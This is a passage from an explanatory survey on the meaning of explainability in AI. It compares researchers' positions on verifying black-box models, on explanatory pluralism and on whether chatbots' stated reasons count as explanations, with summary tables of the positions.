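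Afroogh and colleagues propose verifying the outputs of black boxes instead of trying to explain the models to end users. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades because clinical trials showed that it works, although they don't fully understand how. Similarly, experts would test a model's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify it for particular uses. Users would rely on the certified model as patients rely on a prescription.

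They cite a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A biased model with explanations lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. Checking the model against known diagnoses might have exposed the bias.

They also argue that post-hoc explanation is self-defeating. Suppose a second model explains a black box. If the second model is complete and faithful, the black box has become an understandable model and needs no explanation. If it is not, a third model has to explain how the second relates to the black box, a fourth has to explain the third, and so on without end.

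Neither half of this argument is convincing. An explanation that makes a black box understandable has succeeded, even if nobody needs a further explanation afterwards. Users of an imperfect explanation do need to know how large its errors are and where they occur, but they can measure this. Physicists measured the errors of the ideal gas law, Fleisher's example of a useful simplification, without needing an endless series of further theories.

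A rejected applicant can learn from a verification certificate how often the model is right, but not why the bank refused her, which she may be entitled to know under the GDPR. Afroogh and colleagues would reply that an unfaithful explanation would not give her the reason either, and that expert approval would only turn it into "expert-endorsed misinformation". That is a good reason to reject unfaithful explanations, but the bank can give her a true answer without a second model by rerunning its own model on an altered copy of her record.

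### Keeping several senses apart

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a single definition of explainability. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguishes four kinds of explanation, each with its own standard of success.

| Kind | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Expose the model's inner mechanisms | "One unit adds the rent and the other subtracts it, so it cancels" |
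| Explication | Make an output understandable | "Your score is 2 because your debt is 1" |
| Expectation | Form stable generalisations about the model | "The score rises by 2 for each unit of debt" |
| Role | Justify using the model in its social setting | "Staff use the score to decide which applications to review" |

Yao's pluralism limits what counts as an explanation by relying on Woodward's idea that causes are things we could use to change an outcome. Each kind of explanation identifies a different point at which someone could intervene, and it succeeds if intervening there has the intended effect. Yao also separates whether an explanation is true from whether it helps anyone understand, two questions that researchers often treat as one.

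Labels of this kind would settle much of the argument over the reasons chatbots give for their answers. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that these reasons are not explanations because they do not accurately reflect the process that produced the answer, and suggests calling them "exoplanations". *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that they are explanations, because when we ask someone "why did you say that?", we usually want reasons that would make sense of the answer rather than a report on the speaker's brain.

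Both sides accept that the chatbot is not giving a trace of its internal activity, so much of their disagreement is about what "explainability" should mean. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) allows both senses in a similar dispute. A stated reason can help a user understand or contest a decision, but it needs stronger evidence to count as a scientific explanation of that decision.

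The meaning of "explainability" has practical consequences when people use a chatbot's reasons to predict what it will do. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a clinic worker asks an AI assistant what would stop it from recommending fast-track treatment for a patient. The assistant mentions a normal blood test and a less worrying heart trace. The worker then asks what would happen if only the blood test changed, and the assistant replies that this depends on the overall picture.

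With a simple linear model, a user could enter a normal blood test result and see whether the recommendation changed. The paper's criterion is therefore whether a system gives users a stable structure that they can inspect, modify and hold accountable. The assistant doesn't provide one, whether or not we call its replies explanations.

### Where the positions really differ

| Position | What needs explaining | Must an explanation give causes? | Is the audience part of the definition? |
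|---|---|---|---|
| Karimi | The data, the model or a decision | Yes, for a complete answer | No, though the audience affects the level of detail |
| Bordt and colleagues | The model as a function | No | No, but someone must state the question |
| Marques-Silva and Huang | One output | It must give a logical guarantee | No |
| Miller | A decision | Yes | Yes |
| Mahon and colleagues | An output | It builds on what would have changed the output | Yes |
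| Moshkovitz and colleagues | Whatever the task requires | Depends on the task | Yes |
| Rudin | The whole model | The model's own calculation is the explanation | Yes, since people must be able to read it |
| Afroogh and colleagues | Internal workings, for developers | Yes, if it claims to explain the world | End users get verified outputs instead |
| Yao | Depends on the kind of explanation | Yes, something we could change | For some kinds |

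Many of these positions are compatible because they concern different things. Karimi's hardest cases concern effects in the world, such as how a lower rent would change an applicant's debts, while Marques-Silva and Huang consider only what the model does with its inputs. Some researchers hold several of the positions. Karimi is also among those who want verification to replace post-hoc explanation, and Rudin helped to write the checklist for explainability papers.

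The disagreement about causes is smaller than it looks. Karimi accepts correlations for detecting patterns, and Bordt and colleagues warn readers not to mistake them for causes in the world. Marques-Silva and Huang define their explanations by logic, but a guarantee that the result would stay the same whatever the other entries were also answers a what-if question. Anyone who can run a model can supply the causal evidence for a claim about how it responds to its entries. The remaining dispute is whether a summary that answers no what-if questions should be called an explanation.

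The disagreement about the audience is deeper. Erasmus and colleagues would count a derivation that nobody can follow as an explanation, while Miller treats explaining as something that happens between people. These views call for different evidence. A proof is enough to show that a set of entries guarantees a result, but only a study with users can show that an explanation helps them understand it. Of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues counted, 89% did not include such a study.
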